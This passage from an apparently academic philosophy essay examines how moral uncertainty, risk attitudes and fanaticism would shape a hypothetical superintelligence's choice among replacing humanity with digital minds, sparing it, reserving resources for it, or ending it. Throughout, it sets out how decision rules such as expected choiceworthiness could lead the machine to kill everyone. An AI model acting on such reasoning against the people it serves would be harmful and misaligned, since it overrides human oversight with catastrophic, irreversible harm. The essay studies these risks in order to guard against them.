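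Pettigrew builds this kind of reasoning into an argument against longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future and making it go well. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. Four futures are possible:

| Future | Value in very happy years of life | Probability if the donor does nothing |
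|---|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes adjust in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund then raises expected value by about a billion very happy years of life. Yet for an agent with the risk function p<sup>1.5</sup>, the Quiet End Foundation is best and the Happy Future Fund is worst. In Pettigrew's model, a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one, but this risk function gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one.

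Pettigrew considers this level of aversion moderate. With it, Sheila would value a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100 species as much as seeing about 35 for certain. He also argues that counting digital minds wouldn't change the ranking in humanity's favour. A larger population has more beings to suffer as well as more to flourish, and multiplying every value by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. With p<sup>1.6</sup>, the Quiet End Foundation still ranks first even if art and knowledge make the long happy future eight times as valuable.

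So far the argument applies only to agents who are averse to risk. Pettigrew uses the example of a mountaineer leading seven others on one rope to extend it to everyone. She must decide whether to continue towards the summit. If she falls, they will all be badly hurt. She can't consult the others, but she knows that three of the eight climbers would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, even though most of the group would go on.

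Buchak explains such cases with the rule that someone choosing for another person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strong, since a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious shouldn't determine the choice. He would combine the attitudes of everyone affected, giving cautious people extra weight only when the choice might harm them. Because most people are averse to risk and future people probably will be too, he thinks it plausible that even a donor who doesn't mind risk should support the Quiet End Foundation.

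Pettigrew does not recommend that anyone act on this conclusion. Many readers will take it as proof that something is wrong with the longtermist's values or with judging acts by their consequences. Pettigrew is agnostic about the overall conclusion, writing "I confess, I don't know". He wants people to think harder about how risk should affect moral decisions.

### Whose caution should count?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that an agent should defer to other people's attitudes to risk unless it is their elected representative or legal proxy. Many people share Pettigrew's intuition that the mountaineer should turn back, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent would explain it more naturally, though they don't claim that this duty exists. Such a duty would also explain the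 common intuition that a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. If this is the better explanation, the mountaineer example doesn't support quietly ending humanity without people's consent, because killing everyone would itself harm them without it.

Deferring to other people also requires a way to combine their attitudes. In an example Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use, one policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and gives Bob a 1 per cent chance of a large one. The other gives Ann a 98 per cent chance of the small benefit and a 1 per cent chance of the large one, and gives Bob a 2 per cent chance of the small one. Under Buchak's theory, Ann and Bob can both reasonably prefer the first policy. But the chances can be arranged so that the two policies give out the same benefits in every circumstance,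 though sometimes to different people.

Mogensen discusses a similar case and argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out how good each gamble is for each person, then adding the results. That favours the policy both people prefer. Pettigrew's calculation adds up everyone's wellbeing first and applies caution to the total, which makes the two policies equally good. But Mogensen's method can't replace Pettigrew's in an argument about extinction. Most future people will exist only if humanity survives, so there is no answer to how good the whole gamble is for them. Mogensen concludes that respect for their attitudes may be irrelevant to decisions about the distant future.

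Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a related difficulty, a version of the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child in her settled thirties who will certainly be fairly content but will love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk counts in favour of the other choice, so she should have chosen differently.

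One could instead judge each option by the attitudes to risk of the people it would create. This has odd results too, because a parent might then have a reason to raise a child somewhere slightly worse if growing up there would make the child fonder of risk. The problem would be far worse for a superintelligence that designed the minds it created, because it could justify almost any gamble by filling the universe with minds that were fond of risk.

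None of this helps if the machine is itself averse to risk and doesn't defer to anyone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that extinction is often a poor way to prevent a miserable future. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, making a middling or happy future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. In the small example, if the machine could turn the whole 1 per cent chance of a terrible future into a chance of a neutral one, survival would be worth +0.04 and would beat extinction. But the machine would have to remove almost all of the chance of misery, because survival loses again if that chance stays above about 0.02 per cent.

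They add that humans could probably hasten extinction only by violent means, such as war or engineered disease, which would also make a miserable future more likely. This is a good objection to a human campaign for extinction, but it has less force against a superintelligence that could carry out END painlessly.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that, under Buchak's theory, even a cautious machine can prefer acting at once to waiting and learning more. In their example, there is a 30 per cent chance that civilisation on every planet becomes a dystopia worth −100 and a 70 per cent chance that it becomes a utopia worth +100. With r(p) = p², surviving on one planet is worth −2, so humanity prefers extinction. If it waits, it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the technology to end civilisation on a second planet as well, which it would also want to do. Yet going extinct at once is worth −2, while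 waiting is worth −15.5. Waiting is worth less because it adds a possible outcome, in which both planets are empty, that takes more weight away from the best outcome than from the worst.

Pettigrew's argument also depends on the agent having settled on one theory of value. Suppose the machine accepts his reasoning that the total view should rank END above LEAVE, and the two swap scores on that view, giving END 20 and LEAVE 0. If these are the only two options and the other scores stay the same, LEAVE still has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 46 to 21.4, because the rights and human-centred views are unaffected. It also has the higher risk-weighted value, by 21.2 to 10.1. But if the total view counts for more than about 3.8 times as much as before, END has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

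## The view that a moral agent should not hedge

Every rule so far makes the machine's choice depend on its credences in moral theories. The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that moral doubts in themselves affect what anyone ought to do. If they are right, a superintelligence ought to do what the true moral theory requires, even if it thinks that theory is almost certainly false.

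### Duties that don't depend on belief

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) defends normative externalism, the view that the most important standards for judging what people do are external to them. On this view, people ought to meet the right standards even if they don't know what those are, or if they have good evidence for the wrong ones.

Weatherson starts with two cases that look alike. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly holds sweetener but might hold arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is almost certain that eating meat is permissible, but she thinks it might be seriously wrong. Weatherson agrees that Carla would do wrong by using the bottle, even if it turned out to hold sweetener. But if eating meat is in fact permissible, he thinks Martha does nothing wrong by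 ordering the steak, because "there is no wrong of moral recklessness". He admits that this view is not intuitive.

One of his arguments is that the simplest principle against moral risk undermines itself. Under this principle, it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a definitely permissible option is available. Martha knows that eating tofu is permissible and thinks that eating steak might not be. If she is certain of the principle, she can infer that eating the steak is definitely wrong, so she can't remain unsure. Anyone who accepted the principle would have to be certain about the ethics of meat one way or the other, which is absurd.

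Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion. She holds that how a person should act usually "depends solely on her non-moral beliefs and credences". In her example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. But he has been listening to a speaker who claims that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he gives this claim 10 per cent credence. His factual beliefs haven't changed, and he knows that women are not inherently worse drivers. If the wrong would be grave enough on the speaker's view, maximising expected choiceworthiness requires Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach Sue, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he refused.

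Her main argument concerns blame. If people's duties depend on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it, and nobody can blame them for doing so. Harman's counterexample is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Max knows that he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy. A factual mistake, however, may excuse someone, as in her example of Anne, who puts cyanide in Bill's coffee thinking it is sugar (*Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, 2011). Harman concludes in *Moral Ignorance and Moral Uncertainty*, a summary of her work, that there is "no interesting question" about how moral credences should guide an uncertain agent.

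Hedden argued against hedging in 2015. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli (2016) lists him among the philosophers who object to maximising expected value across moral theories. Some of these philosophers think comparisons between theories are meaningless. Hedden also supports Weatherson's best-known argument, which is about the motives of people who hedge.

### Caring about people or about being right

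Martha doesn't want to protect the cow, because she has concluded that its interests don't outweigh her dinner. If she orders the tofu, she does so only to avoid acting wrongly, whatever wrongness turns out to be. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling this motive moral fetishism. A good person who dives into a river to save a drowning child acts for the child's sake, not because saving children is the right thing to do.

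Weatherson compares Martha to a man who gets nothing out of art and is almost certain, correctly, that appreciating beauty isn't in itself part of a good life. Weatherson thinks it would be perverse for this man to visit a gallery just in case he was wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit would use up time he could enjoy more elsewhere. If he had two equally easy routes home and only one passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one.

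The charge of fetishism seems to fit the superintelligence in the shared case, which wants to do what is right, whatever that is. People might be safer with a machine that cared about them directly. Weatherson discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is wrong. Weatherson considers him beyond reproach. A machine with similar feelings for people might spare them even if it became convinced that it should choose REPLACE. But a machine that cared directly about the total amount of pleasure in the universe wouldn't be a fetishist either, and it would have no such feelings to keep it from choosing REPLACE.

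Sepielli argues that hedging doesn't require a fetishistic motive. Someone with 50 per cent credence that animal suffering matters can want to prevent the suffering itself, though less strongly than if they were certain. Smith's own later account allows this. He holds that the strength of a rational person's moral motivation depends on how important they think something is and how confident they are in that judgement, and he doesn't regard motives based on uncertain ones as more fetishistic than others.

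Even if hedgers did have a bad motive, Sepielli doubts that it would make hedging wrong. A bad motive can make an action less admirable without making it wrong, and someone who refused to do the right thing because their motives were bad would be more self-absorbed than any hedger.

MacAskill and colleagues think a conscientious person should care both about others and about acting rightly. People who discover that they have been acting wrongly should start to care about whatever made their actions wrong, and caring about acting rightly gives them a reason to do so. This seems particularly important for a superintelligence, because if its designers made it care about the wrong things, its wish to act rightly might be all that could lead it to change what it cares about.

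Weatherson concedes that a person may avoid an action because it might be cowardly or take unfair advantage of others. Sepielli replies that an action might also be murder, which is much harder to justify than cowardice. A machine could then decline REPLACE because it might be murder. But if murder just means wrongful killing, Weatherson's objection still applies. The machine already knows that REPLACE kills people, so it can only doubt whether the killing is wrong, and he thinks that doubt should not influence it.

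### Two meanings of "ought"

Defenders of hedging reply that "ought" has two meanings. MacAskill and colleagues use the example of Susan, the doctor who can split a drug between a woman and a chimpanzee. Splitting it is slightly wrong according to both theories she takes seriously, yet it seems to be what she ought to do. She can accept this without giving up either theory, so this "ought" can't have the meaning it has within them. It must refer to what a conscientious person would do when unsure which theory is true. This also answers Weatherson's argument about the principle against moral risk, because Martha's steak can be a bad choice given her doubts without being definitely wrong.

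Many philosophers compare such cases to cases of factual uncertainty like that of Jill, the doctor who should prescribe the safe drug because one of the other two would kill her patient. According to Claire Field, any other choice would be reckless on most views, but Harman and Weatherson don't extend this verdict to moral uncertainty. According to a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Weatherson denies that we should treat moral and factual uncertainty very similarly.

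MacAskill and Ord argue that without a second meaning of "ought", morality would often give people no usable advice. Telling Susan to do whatever is right helps her as little as telling Jill to prescribe whichever drug works helps Jill. Sepielli considers this the main argument for hedging. It is a strong argument, but it shows only that people need guidance, and an externalist can reply that the guidance they need may not exist.

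Another case from MacAskill and colleagues is harder for externalists to explain. Suppose Susan can pay $5 for a letter in which her future self tells her what she concluded about chimpanzees after long reflection. She clearly ought to buy it before deciding. But on either theory the best option is to give the whole drug to the right patient and keep the $5, so if her only duty is to do what the true theory requires, she ought not to buy the letter. By the same reasoning, if the total view were true and thinking delayed the creation of happy minds, a superintelligence would have no duty to think longer before killing everyone. Weatherson agrees that moral reflection is good, but sees it as an attempt to reconcile one's values rather than a search for what is good. Sepielli sees little difference between the two.

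MacAskill and colleagues agree with Harman that certainty is not an excuse. Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he had been certain that it was right. But Susan has considered all the evidence and is trying to avoid a serious wrong, so they think she deserves praise. Sepielli (2017) replies differently, by basing people's duties on the credences they ought to have instead of the ones they do have. Max's certainty would then give him no excuse, and Bob could disregard the speaker if there were no good reason to take him seriously. Similarly, a credence of 44 per cent in the total view could justify the machine's choice only if that credence was reasonable.

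### Doubts about the decision rule

If a machine can be unsure which moral theory is true, it can also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty. Weatherson illustrates this with an agent who takes three theories seriously. In the example, a score of zero means an option is permissible, and a negative score means it is wrong.

| Option | Theory X (50%) | Theory Y (10%) | Theory Z (40%) | Probability of being permissible | Expected value |
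|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

(Weatherson gives D an expected value of −2, but his scores make it −1. D comes first either way.)

The agent reads that she should choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. She then reads that she should maximise expected value, which means choosing D. Each rule ranks the other's choice last, so she decides to avoid anything that either rule ranks last, and chooses C. The right choice is in fact A, which she thinks is horrible.

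Hedging is meant to give a moral agent a standard that takes her own doubts into account, but any such standard must also apply to agents who doubt it. Weatherson concludes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". He would rather judge people by what is really valuable than by a technical rule for handling uncertainty.

The same problem could determine whether humanity survives. Suppose the machine has 40 per cent credence in My Favourite Theory, which recommends REPLACE in the shared case, 30 per cent in My Favourite Option, which recommends LEAVE, and 30 per cent in maximising expected choiceworthiness, which recommends RESERVE. If it follows the most probable rule, it kills everyone. If it groups the rules by whether they spare humanity and follows the more probable group, humanity survives, because the two rules that spare it have a combined credence of 60 per cent. The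 machine needs yet another rule to choose between these two procedures.

MacAskill and colleagues deny that people's doubts could go on forever. They argue that human minds are limited, so there is a level beyond which nobody can have doubts. If doubt about moral theories is the first level and doubt about the decision rule is the second, it is already hard to work out what doubt at the fourth level would mean. Even if people could have doubts at any single level, they might not be able to have them at every level at once. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that an agent should move up to the first level where it has no doubts and follow the rule it finds there. A superintelligence might be able to continue much further, and the proposal doesn't cover an agent with doubts at every level.

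They also argue that the regress affects any account of rational choice, because people can be unsure how to handle ordinary risks too. Externalism avoids the regress only as an account of duty, so a machine that accepts externalism still has to decide what to do.

### What a superintelligence would owe humanity

In the shared case, an externalist would say that the machine's duty depends on which theory is true, not on its credences. It ought to choose REPLACE if the total view is true, LEAVE if the human-centred view is true, and END if the suffering-focused view is true. If the rights view is true, it must not kill anyone.

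Refusing to hedge would protect people from swamping. If the rights view is true, a tiny credence in the total view can't give the machine a duty to kill, however many happy lives are at stake. Under expected choiceworthiness, a credence of one in a trillion could be enough to create that duty. Harman's example of Bob and Sue appeals for the same reason. It seems wrong for people to lose what they are entitled to just because someone takes a false theory seriously.

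But if the total view is true, people have no moral protection. The machine's 56 per cent credence in other theories then gives it no reason to hold back, and choosing RESERVE would be wrong because it would lose one point of value.

People would lose protection even if the total view rated REPLACE and RESERVE exactly equal, so that the machine could spare humanity without sacrificing anything on that view. If the total view were true, an externalist would have to accept that the machine could permissibly kill everyone, even though it had 26 per cent credence in a view that forbids this and nothing to gain by it. Weatherson calls people hypocrites if they do what they believe is wrong for a trivial gain, but he doesn't apply this criticism to someone who merely has some credence that an action is wrong. Few people would accept that killing everyone in this case was permissible.

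Doubts about facts would still count. Weatherson agrees that if someone thinks killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and thinks there is a real chance that cows have souls, it is immoral for them to eat beef. A machine would likewise have to consider that digital minds might feel nothing. But on the total view, this doubt may not save any humans. On D'Alessandro's figures, a 0.01 per cent reserve would hold 10<sup>19</sup> human lives and take the place of 10<sup>34</sup> digital ones. Even if the chance that digital minds could be happy were only one in a million, the expected loss would be 10<sup>28</sup> happy lives.

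Moral advice can also be evidence about facts. In another of Harman's cases, Betsy doesn't know what a red button does. An adviser whose moral views are as sound as her own says that pressing it is probably a minor duty but has a 10 per cent chance of being gravely wrong. Betsy should leave it alone, because the adviser probably suspects that it could seriously harm someone. A machine might likewise learn of dangers from human objections to REPLACE. But a superintelligence would usually know more facts than its critics, and once it knew everything they knew, it could learn from their objections only that they disagreed with it about morality.

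### How an externalist machine would choose

None of this predicts what an uncertain machine would do. Engineers can't just program it to do what the true theory requires, because they also have to decide how it identifies that theory. It might follow My Favourite Theory, acting on the theory it finds most probable, and so choose REPLACE, but externalism doesn't support that rule either. Weatherson says that people should act on the moral truth, not on whatever view they are almost sure of.

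An externalist could even support building a machine that hedges. Uncertainty about how a machine will behave is uncertainty about facts, which externalists agree matters. If the rights view is true, the designers ought to avoid creating a serious risk that the machine will kill people, so they might make it hedge or forbid it to kill at all. If the total view is true, they ought to build a machine that chooses REPLACE. The designers don't know which theory is true, so externalism leaves them with the same difficulty as the machine.

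A machine might also be unsure whether externalism is correct. Suppose it has 60 per cent credence in externalism and 40 per cent in a hedging rule that recommends RESERVE, and that the rights view permits both LEAVE and RESERVE. RESERVE then has a 55.6 per cent chance of being permissible. This is the 40 per cent from the hedging rule plus 60 per cent of the machine's 26 per cent credence in the rights view. LEAVE has a 27.6 per cent chance, REPLACE 26.4 per cent and END 6 per cent. RESERVE remains the option most likely to be permissible until the machine's credence in externalism passes about 83 per cent.

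An externalist would object that this calculation is itself hedging. If externalism is true, the machine's doubts about externalism are as irrelevant to its duty as its doubts about utilitarianism. Weatherson distrusts any argument that people should act as if a view were true just because it might be. He compares such arguments to Pascal's Wager, which recommends believing in God because of the chance that he exists.

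The objection is consistent, but it doesn't give the machine another way to choose. Sepielli argues that someone who knows they are uncertain and acts without a rule takes a "leap of faith", and so implicitly accepts some way of dealing with uncertainty. He thinks it is better to accept one openly and after some thought. This is a good practical reason for a machine that doubts externalism to hedge, though it doesn't show that externalism is false.

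But hedging would not necessarily save humanity. If the machine hedged by maximising expected choiceworthiness, with astronomical stakes, the 40 per cent would go to REPLACE instead. REPLACE would then have a 66.4 per cent chance of being permissible. Humanity would have been safer with a machine that was certain of externalism and happened to believe in rights.

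## Whether a rule should respond to how much a theory says is at stake

The rules for a morally uncertain machine differ first in how much weight they give to the stakes under each theory. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule ignore the stakes, expected choiceworthiness gives them full weight, and bargaining gives them some.

Stakes matter in ordinary life. Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that people wear seatbelts even though they will probably not crash.

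But a rule that responds to stakes without limit is fanatical, meaning that it prefers even a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of a modest one. The lives of eight billion people are a good of fixed size, so a fanatical machine that counted only wellbeing would give them up for even a tiny chance of enough happy minds.

### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

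| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory about the value of gambles can respond in only three ways:

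- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory sometimes permits refusing an increase of any size in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- An intransitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Every theory must take one of these three options. If a theory isn't timid, some chain of improvements leads from a guaranteed prize to a ticket with any chance of winning, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave intransitivity aside, and a machine with intransitive preferences would risk going round in circles like Ursula.

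A superintelligence might face a similar chain of choices, starting with a flourishing civilisation. Each new plan would create ten times as many happy minds if it succeeded, but would slightly raise the risk that nobody, human or digital, survived. If the machine maximised expected wellbeing, it would accept every plan, and almost certainly nobody would survive.

The caution that Buchak's theory allows would not stop the machine. With the risk function p², a one-in-a-million chance is weighted as one in a trillion, so the payoff would only need to be a million times larger to have the same effect.

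### The case for fanaticism and the case against

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Harris's *Summary* of the paper describes a donor choosing which of two charities to give £1,500. The first would buy mosquito nets and very probably save a life. The second hopes to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would fund the second if it still has a much higher expected value.

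According to Wilkinson, anyone who refuses such gambles must decline attractive-looking trade-offs, as a timid person does when the devil offers them. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their rankings. Their rankings will depend on remote events that their choice can't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. And they will often fail to rank gambles the way they know they would if they learned more.

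Beckstead and Thomas explain how a timid theory can make a choice depend on remote events. Suppose another galaxy may contain a large population, whatever the machine does. One plan adds an equally large population here, but only if a very unlikely event leaves the other galaxy empty. A second plan adds a trillion times as many people here, but only if the other galaxy is full, which is a trillion times more likely. The second plan seems far better, yet a timid theory may deny this because the first plan slightly raises the chance that the universe contains a large population. A timid machine might therefore have to estimate how many people live in galaxies it will never reach to decide whether to keep humanity.

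Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that intuitions against fanaticism, in their full generality, conflict with three very plausible principles: that rankings never run in a circle, that any outcome could be better or worse, and that, in a minimal version, an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. His positive argument supports only a weak version of fanaticism.

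Recklessness also conflicts with basic principles. In the St Petersburg gamble, a ticket has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the ticket's expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever prize the ticket won, its owner would want to exchange it for a fresh ticket, so the ticket counts as better than every prize it could win. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory ranks some gamble above all of its possible outcomes, unless the theory gives up the even more compelling principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

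Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite value. If a tiny chance of a vast finite good is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite good must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are correctly almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend almost all their resources searching for infinite value because they never become completely certain that they won't find it. A superintelligence with this obsession would have a use for all the matter in humanity's reserve.

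Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks people can stop using formal decision theory when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. This may be good advice for people because they can fall back on habit and common sense. A machine deciding what to do with the reachable universe also needs a fallback, and Schwitzgebel's point doesn't settle what its designers should choose.

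Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism is harder to dismiss than that word suggests, but it is only about which gamble has the better prospects. A defender of the rights view could accept the whole argument and still forbid killing people to take the gamble. The danger comes from combining the rights view with the total view by adding up their scores.

Beckstead and Thomas show that even a tiny credence in a reckless theory can make the machine reckless. Suppose that the machine and all its theories rank gambles by expected utility, and that the machine never goes against a ranking that all its theories share. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the machine's own scale is a weighted sum of the theories' scales, with a positive weight for each. If one theory's scale has no upper limit, the sum normally has none either, however small that theory's weight, so the machine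 is reckless even if it is almost certain that recklessness is wrong. The total view's scale has no upper limit, but the wrong of killing humanity is limited unless a theory makes it infinite, because there are only eight billion people to kill.

### Four ways to limit the stakes

A theory with large stakes can override the others even if it is probable, though Beckstead and Thomas's result is most striking for theories the machine thinks are almost certainly false. In the shared case, the machine gives the total view 44 per cent of its credence. A remedy for fanaticism about improbable theories may not stop a theory that probable from overriding the others.

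Two invented changes to the shared case separate these problems. The first version multiplies the total view's scores by 100, which is enough to make REPLACE win under expected choiceworthiness. The second version keeps this change and moves one percentage point of credence from the rights view to a "sanctity view". On the sanctity view, killing humanity is uniquely terrible and scores −1 million, while sparing it scores 0.

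| Method | Total view × 100 | With the sanctity view added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | REPLACE | RESERVE |
| Limiting all scores to between −100 and 100 | LEAVE | LEAVE |
| Ignoring theories with less than 5% credence | REPLACE | REPLACE |
| Trimming 5% of credence from each end | REPLACE | REPLACE |
| Choosing the highest median score | LEAVE | LEAVE |

Without any remedy, REPLACE beats RESERVE by 4,408 to 4,394.4 in the first version. In the second version, the sanctity view lowers REPLACE's score by 10,000 points, and humanity survives because of a theory that the machine thinks is 99 per cent likely to be false.

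**Bounded choiceworthiness.** With a limit of 100 on scores, REPLACE, RESERVE and LEAVE all score 100 on the total view, so that view no longer overrides the others here. LEAVE then wins because of the rights and human-centred views. The limit also cuts the sanctity view's influence from 10,000 points to one. But the choice of limit is arbitrary, and REPLACE would win the first version again if the limit were 10,000.

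Bounds have strange effects near the limit. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one coin toss gives 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10<sup>10</sup> years is close to the upper limit, the first toss counts as better, which seems absurd. A lower limit is even harder to defend, because a machine that had already done enough harm would have almost no reason to avoid doing more.

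Baker notes that bounding some theories doesn't help if the machine has any credence in an unbounded one. Suppose the machine moved 43 of the total view's 44 percentage points of credence to a bounded version with the original scores. The remaining one per cent would still be enough for REPLACE to win once the unbounded version counted for about 3,000 times as much as in the shared case. The machine could instead limit its own overall scale. But if it and its theories all rank gambles by expected utility, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it would sometimes have to go against a ranking that all the theories shared.

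**Discounting tiny credences.** Another response to the devil is to ignore very small probabilities, and a machine could likewise ignore theories in which it has very little credence. This wouldn't exclude the total view in the shared case, where it has a credence of 44 per cent. Any threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude every other theory, since the next most probable has only 26 per cent. But the table's 5 per cent threshold does exclude the sanctity view.

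As with My Favourite Theory, the result depends on how the machine counts theories. Suppose it uses the original scores and keeps the 5 per cent threshold, but divides the rights view equally into six versions and the human-centred view equally into five. It would then ignore all eleven versions, and REPLACE would beat RESERVE by 50 to 46.6.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, so dividing an outcome into many similar ones makes no difference. But creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good still outweighs any certain good.

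Discounting is more useful for doubts about facts. A machine that judged that it had only a negligible chance of reaching other galaxies could leave them out of its calculations, but Häggström's estimate of 10<sup>45</sup> happy minds in the Milky Way would still apply.

**Trimming extreme assessments.** *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the room on the left. The robot has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that scores going left at −1 and going right at −2. It has 1 per cent credence in a deontological theory that scores going left at −10,000, because that would abandon someone in plain danger, and going right at −1,000. The robot goes right because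 that has the higher expected choiceworthiness, −11.98 compared with −100.99 for going left.

Szabo and colleagues propose that, for each option, the robot should remove the theories that give it the lowest and highest scores, up to a fixed share of credence at each end. It then adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. With a limit of 10 per cent, the deontological theory drops out and the robot goes left.

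Szabo and colleagues also define fanaticism formally. A rule is fanatical at a given level, such as 10 per cent, if it is always possible to add theories that together have no more than that much credence but overrule all the others. They prove that expected choiceworthiness and maximin are fanatical at every level. Trimming 10 per cent prevents fanaticism up to that level but not above it. The machine would therefore have to trim at least 44 per cent from each end to remove the total view, whereas 1 per cent is enough to remove the sanctity view.

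Their other proposal is to choose the option with the highest median score. An option's median is the score at which at most half the machine's credence is in theories that rate the option higher, and at most half is in theories that rate it lower. This rule is not fanatical at any level below 50 per cent, so it does protect people from a total view that has 44 per cent of the credence. In the first version, LEAVE has a median of 100, RESERVE 90 and REPLACE 60. Multiplying the total view's scores further makes no difference.

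Under the median, RESERVE wins with the original scores, at 90 to REPLACE's 60 and LEAVE's 20. Raising the stakes on the total view then oddly makes the machine switch to LEAVE, which that view ranks last. A more serious fault, which Szabo and colleagues acknowledge, is that a theory with more than half the credence always determines the choice. If the total view gained slightly more than six percentage points, the machine would choose REPLACE, even if killing people were infinitely wrong on every other theory. They suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise, but in the shared case it leaves the total view untouched.

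Makins proposes keeping the expected-value formula but replacing choiceworthiness, the value a theory assigns to an option, with how much the agent would want the option if the theory were true. The scores for different theories then share a unit, because they all measure the strength of one agent's desires.

Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which giving to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and helping family scores 10, and 60 per cent in a theory on which they score 40 and 60. The charity has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 424 to 40. Suppose, though, that the winner's desire to give to the charity would have a strength of 60 if the first theory were true and 30 if the second were, while the desire to help family would have strengths of 40 and 80 (these figures are invented). Weighted by credence, helping family then wins by 64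 to 42. Makins thinks choosing family is perfectly rational in this case, because instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing good means to one's ends, doesn't require anyone to care only about morality. He adds that such a person may still deserve moral criticism.

The proposal does little to prevent swamping in a machine that wants only to do what is right. If the total view were true, that machine would want REPLACE exactly as much as the total view recommends it, so the astronomical numbers would return. Makins concedes that swamping also returns if moral judgements necessarily provide a motive that overrides all others.

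Designers could instead build a machine that would be weakly motivated by the total view if it were true, but strongly motivated by the sanctity view. Unlike the other remedies, this would limit the total view's influence without also suppressing a theory that treats killing humanity as uniquely terrible. But it would work only because the designers had decided in advance which theories should motivate the machine, and designers who favored the total view could do the reverse.

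## Whether unanimity among theories gives humanity a secure minimum

Limits on scores, credence cut-offs and trimming all require someone to pick a number, and humanity's survival can depend on that number. The cross-theory Pareto condition doesn't require anyone to pick one. It forbids the machine from choosing option B over option A if every theory with positive credence rates A at least as high as B and at least one rates A higher. The condition explains why Jane should order the risotto, since none of the views she takes seriously favours the foie gras.

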